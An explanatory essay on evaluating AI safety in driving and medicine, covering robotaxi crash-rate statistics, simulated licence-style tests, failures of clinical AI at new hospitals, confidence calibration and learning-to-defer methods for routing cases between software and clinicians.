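If a car drives $n$ miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is about $3/n$ per mile. If human drivers crash three times per million miles, the car needs a million crash-free miles before anyone can be fairly confident that it is no worse. A single crash raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and the car then needs nearly 1.6 million miles in total.

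Comparing fatal crash rates takes far more driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four American urban areas, excluding freeways. That is one per 45 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse. The calculation assumes that the car stays the same, but companies keep changing the software.

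According to *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), a Russian news article on Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, the cars had driven 5 million km (3.1 million miles) by mid-October without injuring anyone. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have caused nine injuries and four crashes that set off an airbag over the same distance. When no events have occurred, the upper bound on the expected number is always about three. If each injury came from a separate crash, Tesla's injury rate is therefore very probably no more than a third of the human rate. The evidence on airbag crashes is much weaker, because the upper bound of three is close to the four estimated for human drivers.

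A bigger doubt is whether nine is correct. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that the total excludes miles driven with safety monitors, and that the driverless service keeps to low-speed streets and parking lots. Human drivers also injure fewer people in such places.

### A licence test and a simulated town

Waiting for crashes on public roads also puts the public at risk while evidence accumulates. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose two tests that an outside body could run before a company deploys its cars. Neither test requires knowing how the car's software works.

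The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving licence test, with a separate set of cases for each skill, such as turning left across traffic or stopping for a pedestrian. For a cut-in, where another car moves into the tested car's lane, each case is defined by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. The range of combinations comes from 11,701 cut-ins recorded on real roads. The test grades each case by how hard the tested car would have to brake. It leaves out cases that need almost no braking and cases that need more than human drivers can manage, and samples most densely from the hardest of the rest. To pass, a car has to get through every case three times without a collision.

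The stated 95% confidence in a pass depends on the strong assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. For cut-ins, the researchers set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The 95% is therefore closer to a measure of how much of the range the cases cover than to a probability that the car is safe.

The Driving Intelligence Test simulates whole trips instead. The other cars behave like recorded human drivers, and now and then one of them fails to notice a neighbour. In ordinary simulated traffic almost every trip would be uneventful, so the test picks out the car most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres much more frequent. It then corrects for this by importance sampling, which gives each trip a weight:

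$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(x_i)\,P(A \mid x_i), \qquad W(x_i) = \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the traffic on trip $i$, $P(x_i)$ is its probability in ordinary traffic, $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test, and $P(A \mid x_i)$ is the chance that the tested car crashes in it. In practice, this last term is 1 or 0, because the car either crashes or doesn't.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 20% of these cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 2 per 100,000 trips. If the test puts a cut-in into half of all trips, each trip with a cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A test of 1,000 trips will produce about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 per 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about five million trips to produce 100 crashes.

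The method works less well if the car crashes where nobody expected danger. In the example, a trip without a cut-in has a weight of about 2. A single crash on such a trip would add 2/1,000 to the estimate, which is 100 times the correct answer. Over enough trips these jumps average out, but they make a short test unreliable. This is a concern because the test uses a model of human driving to judge which manoeuvres are dangerous, and software can fail in situations that people find easy. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They keep some ordinary behaviour in the test to limit the problem.

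Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of 14 competencies. It handled cut-ins, pedestrians at crosswalks and traffic lights, but when pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 79% of runs. It also failed the unprotected left turn, although it crashed in under 3% of those runs. Passes and fails therefore each cover very different levels of skill. The system passed on cut-ins, for example, but reacted too cautiously to 81% of them, which could get it hit from behind.

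In about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, the system crashed about 3 times per thousand miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about 3 times per million miles, so the system's rate was roughly 1,000 times higher. Unreported minor crashes may explain some of this gap. Even if human drivers reported only 40% of their crashes, though, the system's rate would be about 400 times higher.

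The simulation also uncovered faults that the licence-style test, with its fixed list of scenarios, could easily have missed. At one roundabout the car got stuck while replanning its path, but only when another car was in a particular position relative to it. The car could pass similar scenarios in the test without revealing this fault. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it. The system also drove into aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, and it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light.

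None of these results describes a commercial robotaxi. Researchers widely use the Autoware.Universe platform because it is free, but Liu and colleagues say that it may not perform as well as systems like Waymo's. They also bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact position of everything around it, so the test measured only its decisions. They also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software on a real track, where it passed all ten cases in two competencies. This trial was only meant to show that the test could be run. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

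The simulation can only be as accurate as its model of traffic. The researchers tuned the simulated drivers until they crashed about as often as Michigan's real drivers and in similar ways, but had no real-world data to compare with the simulated traffic density and speeds. Importance sampling corrects for the dangerous events that the test adds, but not for errors in the model of how people drive.

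### The record of a deployed fleet

Waymo's fleet has now driven enough miles to be compared directly with human drivers. The table gives crash involvements per million miles on non-freeway roads, with no human driver in the Waymo cars.

| Source and outcome | Waymo miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: crashes worth reporting to police | 50 million, to end of 2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
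| Teoh and colleagues: injury crashes | 50 million, to end of 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo: any reported injury | 271 million, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: any airbag deployed | 271 million, to June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 271 million, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The hardest part of comparing robotaxi crashes with those of human drivers is counting the same kinds of crash for both. American rules required robotaxi companies to report even tiny scrapes, while people often don't report crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each robotaxi incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents.

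These judgements are subjective, but errors in them are unlikely to explain the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. The gap would disappear only if 139 of the 308 incidents that the researchers excluded should have been counted.

The results by city show how much crash reporting affects the comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Human drivers in the two cities had almost the same rate of injury crashes, yet Phoenix recorded nearly twice as many crashes in total. Many minor crashes by human drivers in San Francisco probably went unrecorded, which makes those drivers look safer than they were. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate.

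Waymo builds its own human baseline from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The company has an interest in the outcome, but it publishes the underlying data, and the insurance institute's independent study of the earlier miles also shows an advantage for Waymo.

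Another complication is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared driverless vehicles from all operators with human-driven ones in crashes above a set severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless vehicles' crashes, or 44% when the driverless vehicle had a passenger, and in 66% of the human drivers' crashes. Empty vehicles thus account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone, but they don't affect how often the cars crash. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, so the 82% reduction in airbag crashes is good evidence that empty seats don't explain all of the safety benefit.

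Jang also shows that tows can be a misleading measure of a crash's severity. Researchers often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle was towed, but robotaxi companies also tow barely damaged cars that can't resume driving by themselves. The federal files include 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Counting every tow made serious reversing crashes appear to be ten times as large a share of robotaxis' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

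Critics have also objected to using human drivers as the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating the average driver does not make a car safe. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that this standard is too low and that crash counts leave out other hazards, such as robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles.

In July 2026 a research programme at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's professional drivers instead. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* warns that robotaxis may have serious crashes more often than these drivers. The report puts Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire fleet.

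This figure is based on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 for-hire fleet crashes in 1.75 billion, according to City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion article that defends Waymo. The 95% intervals overlap widely, at 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the fleet. For injuries of all kinds, where the counts are much larger, the article reports 0.71 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.15 for the fleet.

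The newsletter Changing Lanes points out that one of the three crashes began when a human driver hit a line of stopped cars at 98 mph and pushed one of them into a Waymo. Without that crash, the two rates would be almost identical. But removing it from only one side would be unfair, because some of the for-hire drivers' 16 crashes were probably not their fault either. Kelly McGuinness, who co-wrote the New York report, told Gothamist that robotaxis "just haven't driven enough". She is right about comparing their rates of death and serious injury with those of professional drivers, and the same limitation applies equally to her report's headline.

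This also holds for deaths alone. Human drivers would be involved in about five fatal crashes over 220 million miles, at the rate Teoh and colleagues measured. Waymo had two, according to City Journal. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 14% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to test its fatal crash rate.

These figures also don't cover every road or every company. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites, according to an Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A good record on city streets doesn't help much in judging that problem. Most other operators publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

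### Clinical software outside the test

A missed diagnosis may go unnoticed for months, while a crash is usually obvious, so developers of clinical software rely heavily on old records with known answers. Software that scores well on those records may not perform as well at a new hospital.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. About 34% of the X-rays from one of the original hospitals showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The researchers showed that a program could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, so it could score well partly by recognising the hospital.

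Such differences in prevalence matter even if the program has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals. If both are 90%, a positive result is right 82% of the time where 34% of patients have pneumonia, but only 8% of the time where 1% do.

Equipment and working conditions can also limit how well a machine performs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that when Google tried out software for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics, the software rejected about a fifth of the nurses' photographs as too poor to grade. A test on clear photographs would not have revealed this problem.

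The best-known failure is a sepsis warning system from Epic, whose software holds many American hospitals' patient records. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outsiders had properly checked it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. The system raised an alert in 18% of all stays, but only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis, and it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

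In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A later Michigan study of the original system, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests why it had seemed more accurate than it was. Once doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and antibiotics, and these orders appear in the record. The system's warnings may therefore have depended on doctors' own suspicions, and such warnings are of little use to those doctors. When the researchers counted only the scores it gave before doctors had reacted, the system did no better than chance.

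Language models that advise the public depend on what users tell them. In an Oxford-led trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and judged what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group using their usual methods, such as a search engine.

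Many participants left out important symptoms, and some didn't accept the right suggestion when a model made it. They were acting out illnesses they didn't have, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But the tested models' scores on medical exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict how badly real users would do, so the only way to find out is to test newer models with people.

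Studies of real care provide stronger evidence when they follow patients long enough to find what the software missed. MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The researchers then counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

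This is much better evidence than a score on old scans. But it applies to the software and radiologists working together, so it doesn't show that software such as Vara's can safely clear scans that no radiologist sees.

One of the largest studies of language models in real clinics is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health. It covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with an AI assistant that checked their notes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the AI group did not report significantly better recoveries. The assistant did better here than the chatbots in the Oxford-led trial, perhaps partly because clinicians know which symptoms to write down.

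### Whether a model's confidence is informative

A program that makes mistakes is much safer if it gives a low probability of being right when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers check this by grouping cases by the program's stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

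Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in group $b$, and $N$ is the total. Take a hypothetical program that reads 1,000 scans.

| Stated confidence | Scans | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 6 percentage points. The program is overconfident, but its confidence is still useful because a doctor who checked only the 400 less confident scans would see 130 of its 190 mistakes.

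A low calibration error is not enough by itself. The program is right 81% of the time, so if it gave 81% confidence for every scan, its calibration error would be zero, but the doctor could not use the confidence scores to decide which scans to check.

Language models have had this second problem with medical questions. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar and colleagues asked 12 models 1,965 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. GPT-4o's confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones, but it averaged only 5.4 percentage points higher when the answer was right. The less accurate models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B, for example, was right 46% of the time but had an average confidence of 76%. These models are also old, and the study tested only the confidence they stated in words.

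Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that disagreement was a good sign of an invented answer, including on biomedical questions. This method can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

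Developers can often correct overconfidence in programs that read images by rescaling the programs' probabilities to fit cases with known answers. The correction may fail when the images change. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, showed that calibration got worse as they distorted photographs more heavily, even for programs that were well calibrated on clean ones. Their photographs were not medical, but a new scanner could have a similar effect.

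A change of patients can ruin a program's calibration even if the images look the same. Suppose a program correctly gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing pneumonia at a hospital where 34% of patients have it. At a hospital where only 1% of patients have pneumonia, the same X-ray should get a probability of about 2%. A program that still gives it 50% is badly overconfident, and the second hospital can't detect the error from the image alone. It needs confirmed diagnoses from its own patients.

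## Deciding whether the person or the machine should act

Calibrated confidence gives the machine's chance of being right about a scan. To decide who should read the scan, a hospital also needs the clinician's chance of being right. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains programs to compare the two chances and hand the case to a person when the person is more likely to be right.

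### The deferral rule

For a case $x$ with correct answer $y$, let $h(x)$ be the machine's answer and $m$ the clinician's. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the machine defers and 0 if it answers by itself. The combined loss is the share of cases that the pair gets wrong:

$$L(h, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - r(x))\,\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m \neq y]\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so only the mistakes of whoever decides the case count. If the machine keeps the case, it does best to give the most probable answer, and its expected loss is one minus that answer's probability. If it defers, the expected loss is one minus the clinician's chance of being right. The combined loss is therefore lowest when the machine defers every case for which

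$$P(m = y \mid x) \ge \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

Both chances have to be for the case at hand. Suppose that a clinic sees two types of case in equal numbers.

| Who reads | Type A right | Type B right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads everything | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Machine reads everything | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Clinician reads A, machine reads B | 95% | 85% | 90% |

A clinic that compared only average accuracy would let the machine read every case. Sending type A cases to the clinician gives more accurate readings, even though the clinician is less accurate overall. The clinic can't use the machine's confidence to decide which cases to send, because a calibrated machine that can't exceed 85% accuracy on either type is equally confident about both. It has to estimate the clinician's skill on each type instead.

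In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while an AI program was better at diagnosing early scarring. A second program that chose between them cut the number of scans needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

An older approach, rejection learning, does not account for the clinician's skill. The machine gives no answer when its confidence is below a fixed level, regardless of who will take the case. Some clinical proposals still work this way. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that recommends treatment for heart failure patients whose kidneys begin to fail. It gives no recommendation when the plausible effects of a treatment range from helpful to harmful. This is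 a sensible precaution, but the program does not estimate whether the doctor will do any better with those patients.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer. In one of its examples, a program that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still judge them itself if the doctor is even worse at detecting them.

They tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using simulated decision-makers who had information that the program lacked. In one test, they made the decision-maker unreliable for one group of people by reversing each of its decisions about that group with a probability of 30%. The decision-maker was then less accurate overall than the program, but the best combinations of the two beat either alone. The deferring program achieved this by passing on more cases from the group that the decision-maker judged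 well.

### Making the rule trainable

Programs usually learn through many small adjustments, each of which reduces the loss a little. The combined loss is a poor guide for this because it counts mistakes, and a small adjustment usually changes no answers at all. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a smooth substitute. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, next to the diagnoses. The program divides 100% among all of these answers and picks the one with the largest share. Its training loss for a single case is

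$$-\log s_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

where $s_y$ is the share given to the correct diagnosis and $s_{\text{defer}}$ is the share given to deferring. The first term rewards the program for favouring the correct diagnosis. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases that the clinician got right.

With enough data and a flexible enough program, the shares become proportional to the probabilities that the deferral rule compares. Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia, and that the clinician diagnoses 80% of these patients correctly. The weights are 0.7 for pneumonia, 0.3 for no pneumonia and 0.8 for deferring. They add up to 1.8, so the shares are 39%, 17% and 44%, and the program defers. If the clinician were right only 60% of the time, the share for deferring would fall to 38% and the share for pneumonia would rise to 44%,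 so the program would answer by itself.

To get the program's estimate of how often a clinician is right, a hospital has to convert the share the program gives to deferral. In theory, a share of $s$ corresponds to a chance of $s/(1-s)$, so 44% means the clinician is right about 80% of the time. But training doesn't prevent an imperfect program from giving deferral a share of 60%, which would correspond to an impossible 150%. The program may still assign cases correctly between the clinician and itself, but its shares are an unreliable measure of the clinician's skill.

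Another approach is to train one program to diagnose and another to predict the clinician's mistakes, and then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag train the two together because a simple program can't be good at everything. If the clinician handles one type of case well, the program should concentrate on the others. In simulations with very simple programs, joint training got 6.4 percentage points more cases right than separate training, but only with a setting that made the program ignore the diagnosis of any case the expert had got right. Under the standard loss, joint training did no better. In a hospital, a program trained with that setting would be a poor substitute on the clinician's cases if the clinician were away.

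Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images of everyday objects and a simulated expert who recognised five of the ten kinds, joint training got 70% right, compared with 62% for separate training.

The mathematical guarantee for the loss assumes a program that can represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the guarantee does not carry over to limited programs. Training such a program with this loss, or its extensions to several experts, may not find a perfect division of work with the expert, even when the program is capable of one.

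### Unequal costs and limited time

The basic rule counts all mistakes equally, which can send cases to the wrong reader. If 20% of the patients in some group have cancer and the machine cannot distinguish them from the rest, it would be right 80% of the time by clearing the whole group. A clinician who finds 90% of the cancers and clears 70% of the healthy patients would be right 74% of the time, so the rule would assign these patients to the machine.

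Now suppose that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, clearing everyone has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 per patient. The machine would do better to call everyone diseased, which has an expected loss of 0.8. The clinician's expected loss is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 1 = 0.44$$

The machine should therefore defer. Mozannar and Sontag's general version of the loss allows for unequal penalties like these and for a penalty for consulting the clinician. In this example, deferring is worthwhile as long as the consultation penalty is less than 0.36, about a third of the penalty for a false alarm.

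Clinicians may also lack time for every case the rule would send them. If they can read only a fixed number, they should get the cases where deferring to them reduces the expected loss most. In the clinic with two types of case, a clinician with time for a fifth of all patients should read only type A, and the clinic would then get 87% of cases right.

The cost of deferring also rises when cases are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, let the deferral rule depend on the length of the queue. The machine defers when its chance of being right is below

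$$\tau = 1 - \frac{M}{c}$$

where $c$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $M$ is the full cost of sending one more case to the experts, including the delay it causes to others. If a wrong answer costs 10 and a review costs 1, the machine defers whenever its chance of being right is below 90%. If a long queue raises the full cost to 3, it defers only below 70%.

Their program starts with no data on how reliable the machine is at each level of confidence, and it gets that data only from the cases it defers. If the machine got several early cases right by luck, the program could stop deferring that kind of case and never receive the reviews that would show the mistake. To prevent this, it uses a pessimistic estimate of the machine's reliability until enough reviews have come back.

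Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, with language models as the machine. Accounting for the queue made a large difference when reviews were slow. But the tests used simulated experts who were assumed to be always right. The method therefore models only the machine's reliability, and would send a type B case to the clinician who gets 40% of such cases wrong.

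### A new clinician with few past decisions

A program that models the clinician needs past cases with both a confirmed diagnosis and that clinician's own answer. If a clinician is right about 80% of the time, it takes about 250 cases to estimate their accuracy to within 5 percentage points. A hospital that wanted separate estimates for ten types of case would need about 2,500 cases from each clinician, and it would have none from a newly hired doctor.

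One remedy is to predict the missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag used human labels for 5,000 images of everyday objects to train a program that predicts when a person will be wrong. They then used its predictions in place of the missing answers for 50,000 more images. Their expert was a simulated average person, whose answers they drew at random from the labels that online workers had given each image. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time and consulted the expert on about half the images. A rival system that estimated the two confidences separately scored 95.1%, so it was no more accurate than asking the expert every time.

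Five thousand labels is still a lot to ask of a new doctor. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, try to manage with far fewer by using what a program has learned about other experts. Their method works as follows:

1. A network learns to recognise the images and to describe each one as a list of numbers.
2. A second network takes a small set of an expert's past decisions, each consisting of an image, the correct answer and the expert's answer. It turns them into a profile of the expert.
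3. Given a new image, the program gives most weight to the expert's decisions on similar images and predicts whether the expert will be right.
4. These predictions fill in the answers that each expert never gave, which produces enough data to train the deferring program.
5. When a new expert arrives, the program makes a profile from a few of their decisions and adjusts its deferrals to fit. It does not need retraining.

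With 100 labelled images per expert, the system got about 89% of one set of everyday images right. The machine alone got 76%, the experts alone about 82%, and a system that ignored the differences between experts 86%. Half of the experts in the test were new to the system.

However, all ten experts were simulated in a way that made them unusually easy to profile. Each was always right about eight of the ten kinds of object and always wrong about the other two, so one example of each kind was enough to profile an expert completely. Clinicians are less consistent. A doctor who is right about 90% of some type of case will get five out of five right 59% of the time, and one who is right about 80% will do so 33% of the time, so five correct answers are weak evidence for telling the two apart.

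Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent answers in the small starting set can make the results much worse. Their system also did worse than the machine alone when the experts recognised only two kinds of object, because it still deferred too many images to them. A clinician's old decisions can also be misleading if their skill has since changed, the problem Mou and colleagues address.

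### Treating the expert's answer as evidence

All of these systems use the expert's answer unchanged, which wastes information if the expert makes predictable mistakes. Suppose a radiologist's tumour measurements are 4 mm too large on average, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, while a program's are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 3 mm. The radiologist's mean squared error is 4² + 1² = 17 and the program's is 9, so the program would never defer to the radiologist. Subtracting 4 mm from each of the radiologist's measurements would reduce their mean squared error to 1.

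Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, present a program that learns such corrections while it decides whom to ask. If it consults an expert, its final estimate is

$$\hat{Y} = M + \Delta(M - h)$$

where $M$ is the expert's answer, $h$ is the program's own estimate, and $\Delta$ is a correction that can depend on how far apart they are. In the tumour example, $\Delta$ is always −4 mm. The program chooses the correction before it sees the answer, and improves it after learning the truth. For a new expert, it can borrow a correction learned from everyone, and then rely more on the expert's own record if that works better.

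A useful expert looks bad until the program has learned the right correction, and the program would never learn it if it stopped asking that expert too early. Montreuil and colleagues therefore calculate how much of an expert's apparent error could come from an unfinished correction, and judge experts with short records more leniently.

They tested the program on one artificial data set and three sets of weather records, charging it a fee each time it consulted an expert. The sum of its squared error and fees was 7% lower than the best competing method's on one set of weather records and 2% to 3% lower on the other three data sets. All the competing methods used the experts' answers unchanged. The experts were simulated sensors, artificial sources or other forecasting programs, not humans.

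Weather is also a convenient subject because the true temperature is known soon after every forecast. The method relies on this, but a hospital may never learn the true diagnosis of a patient who isn't sent for a biopsy. The method also assumes that asking an expert doesn't affect the outcome. That is a safe assumption for weather, but a doctor's answer may lead to treatment that changes the patient's outcome. The underlying idea is still good for medicine, and Dawid and Skene's method already applies it to diagnoses by weighting each reader's call by that reader's error rates.

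### Routing real scans

The systems tested on real clinicians' readings use much cruder estimates of skill. The best known is CoDoC, from Google and its sister company DeepMind. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and a version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic program and takes only that program's score for each scan as input. It learns from past cases that include the score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether relying on the clinicians or the program would have given better results, and it defers to the clinicians at the scores where they did better. Because few scans have any particular score, it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores.

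CoDoC models the clinicians' skill, but only as an average over all of them at each score. It has no separate estimate for each radiologist and cannot distinguish two types of scan that get the same score.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In ordinary British screening, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The researchers tuned CoDoC in two ways.

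| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, ordinary double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Diagnostic program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The version of CoDoC tuned for specificity would have spared about 200 healthy women a false alarm without missing more cancers than the radiologists, and would have reduced the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The version tuned for sensitivity is harder to judge. It would have found about 14 more cancers but also raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse than the radiologists' because their test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points, which is very generous for screening.

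CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more scans from women over 70, for whom the diagnostic program gave too many false alarms. In a test on radiologists absent from its training data, it also improved on the sensitivity or specificity of every one, which is reassuring for a hospital with new staff. But CoDoC does not try to send each radiologist the right scans, which is harder than outperforming each radiologist working alone.

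Results were mixed for tuberculosis. The researchers tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, combining radiologists with five commercial programs. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the programs but gave no significant benefit for the two best. To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test answers. Even with this unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing for those two programs.

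That rules out a useful rule based on the score alone, but the radiologists may still have had something to add. In the clinic with two types of case, every rule based on the machine's confidence would also fail, but a rule that distinguished type A from type B would gain five percentage points.

These results all come from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The radiologists had read the scans in a normal mix of cases. If a program sent them only the scans that were difficult for it, they might become more careful or more tired, or start to expect disease in every scan.

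The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem because its radiologists worked with AI during real screening. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for them. The AI reduced screen reading by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. In early 2026, that article described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

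This saving did not come with a meaningful rise in cancers found between screenings, which the trial defined as a rise of more than 20%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues estimate in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That interval is too wide to establish a reduction, although ecancer, a medical news site, reported the 12% as established. The increase in sensitivity is better supported. It held across ages and levels of breast density, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

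MASAI tested a simpler kind of routing than learning to defer, because the software never decided a case alone and had no model of the radiologists' skill. It routed scans by a score estimating how likely a woman was to have cancer, whereas a second reader is most useful when the first is likely to be wrong and the second is likely to notice. High-scoring scans may often meet both conditions, but an obvious tumour also scores high and hardly needs a second opinion.

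The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the routing. The radiologists in the AI group also had the software's marks, which may account for most of the extra cancers they found. To separate the two effects, a trial would have to give both groups the marks and use the risk scores to assign readers in only one.

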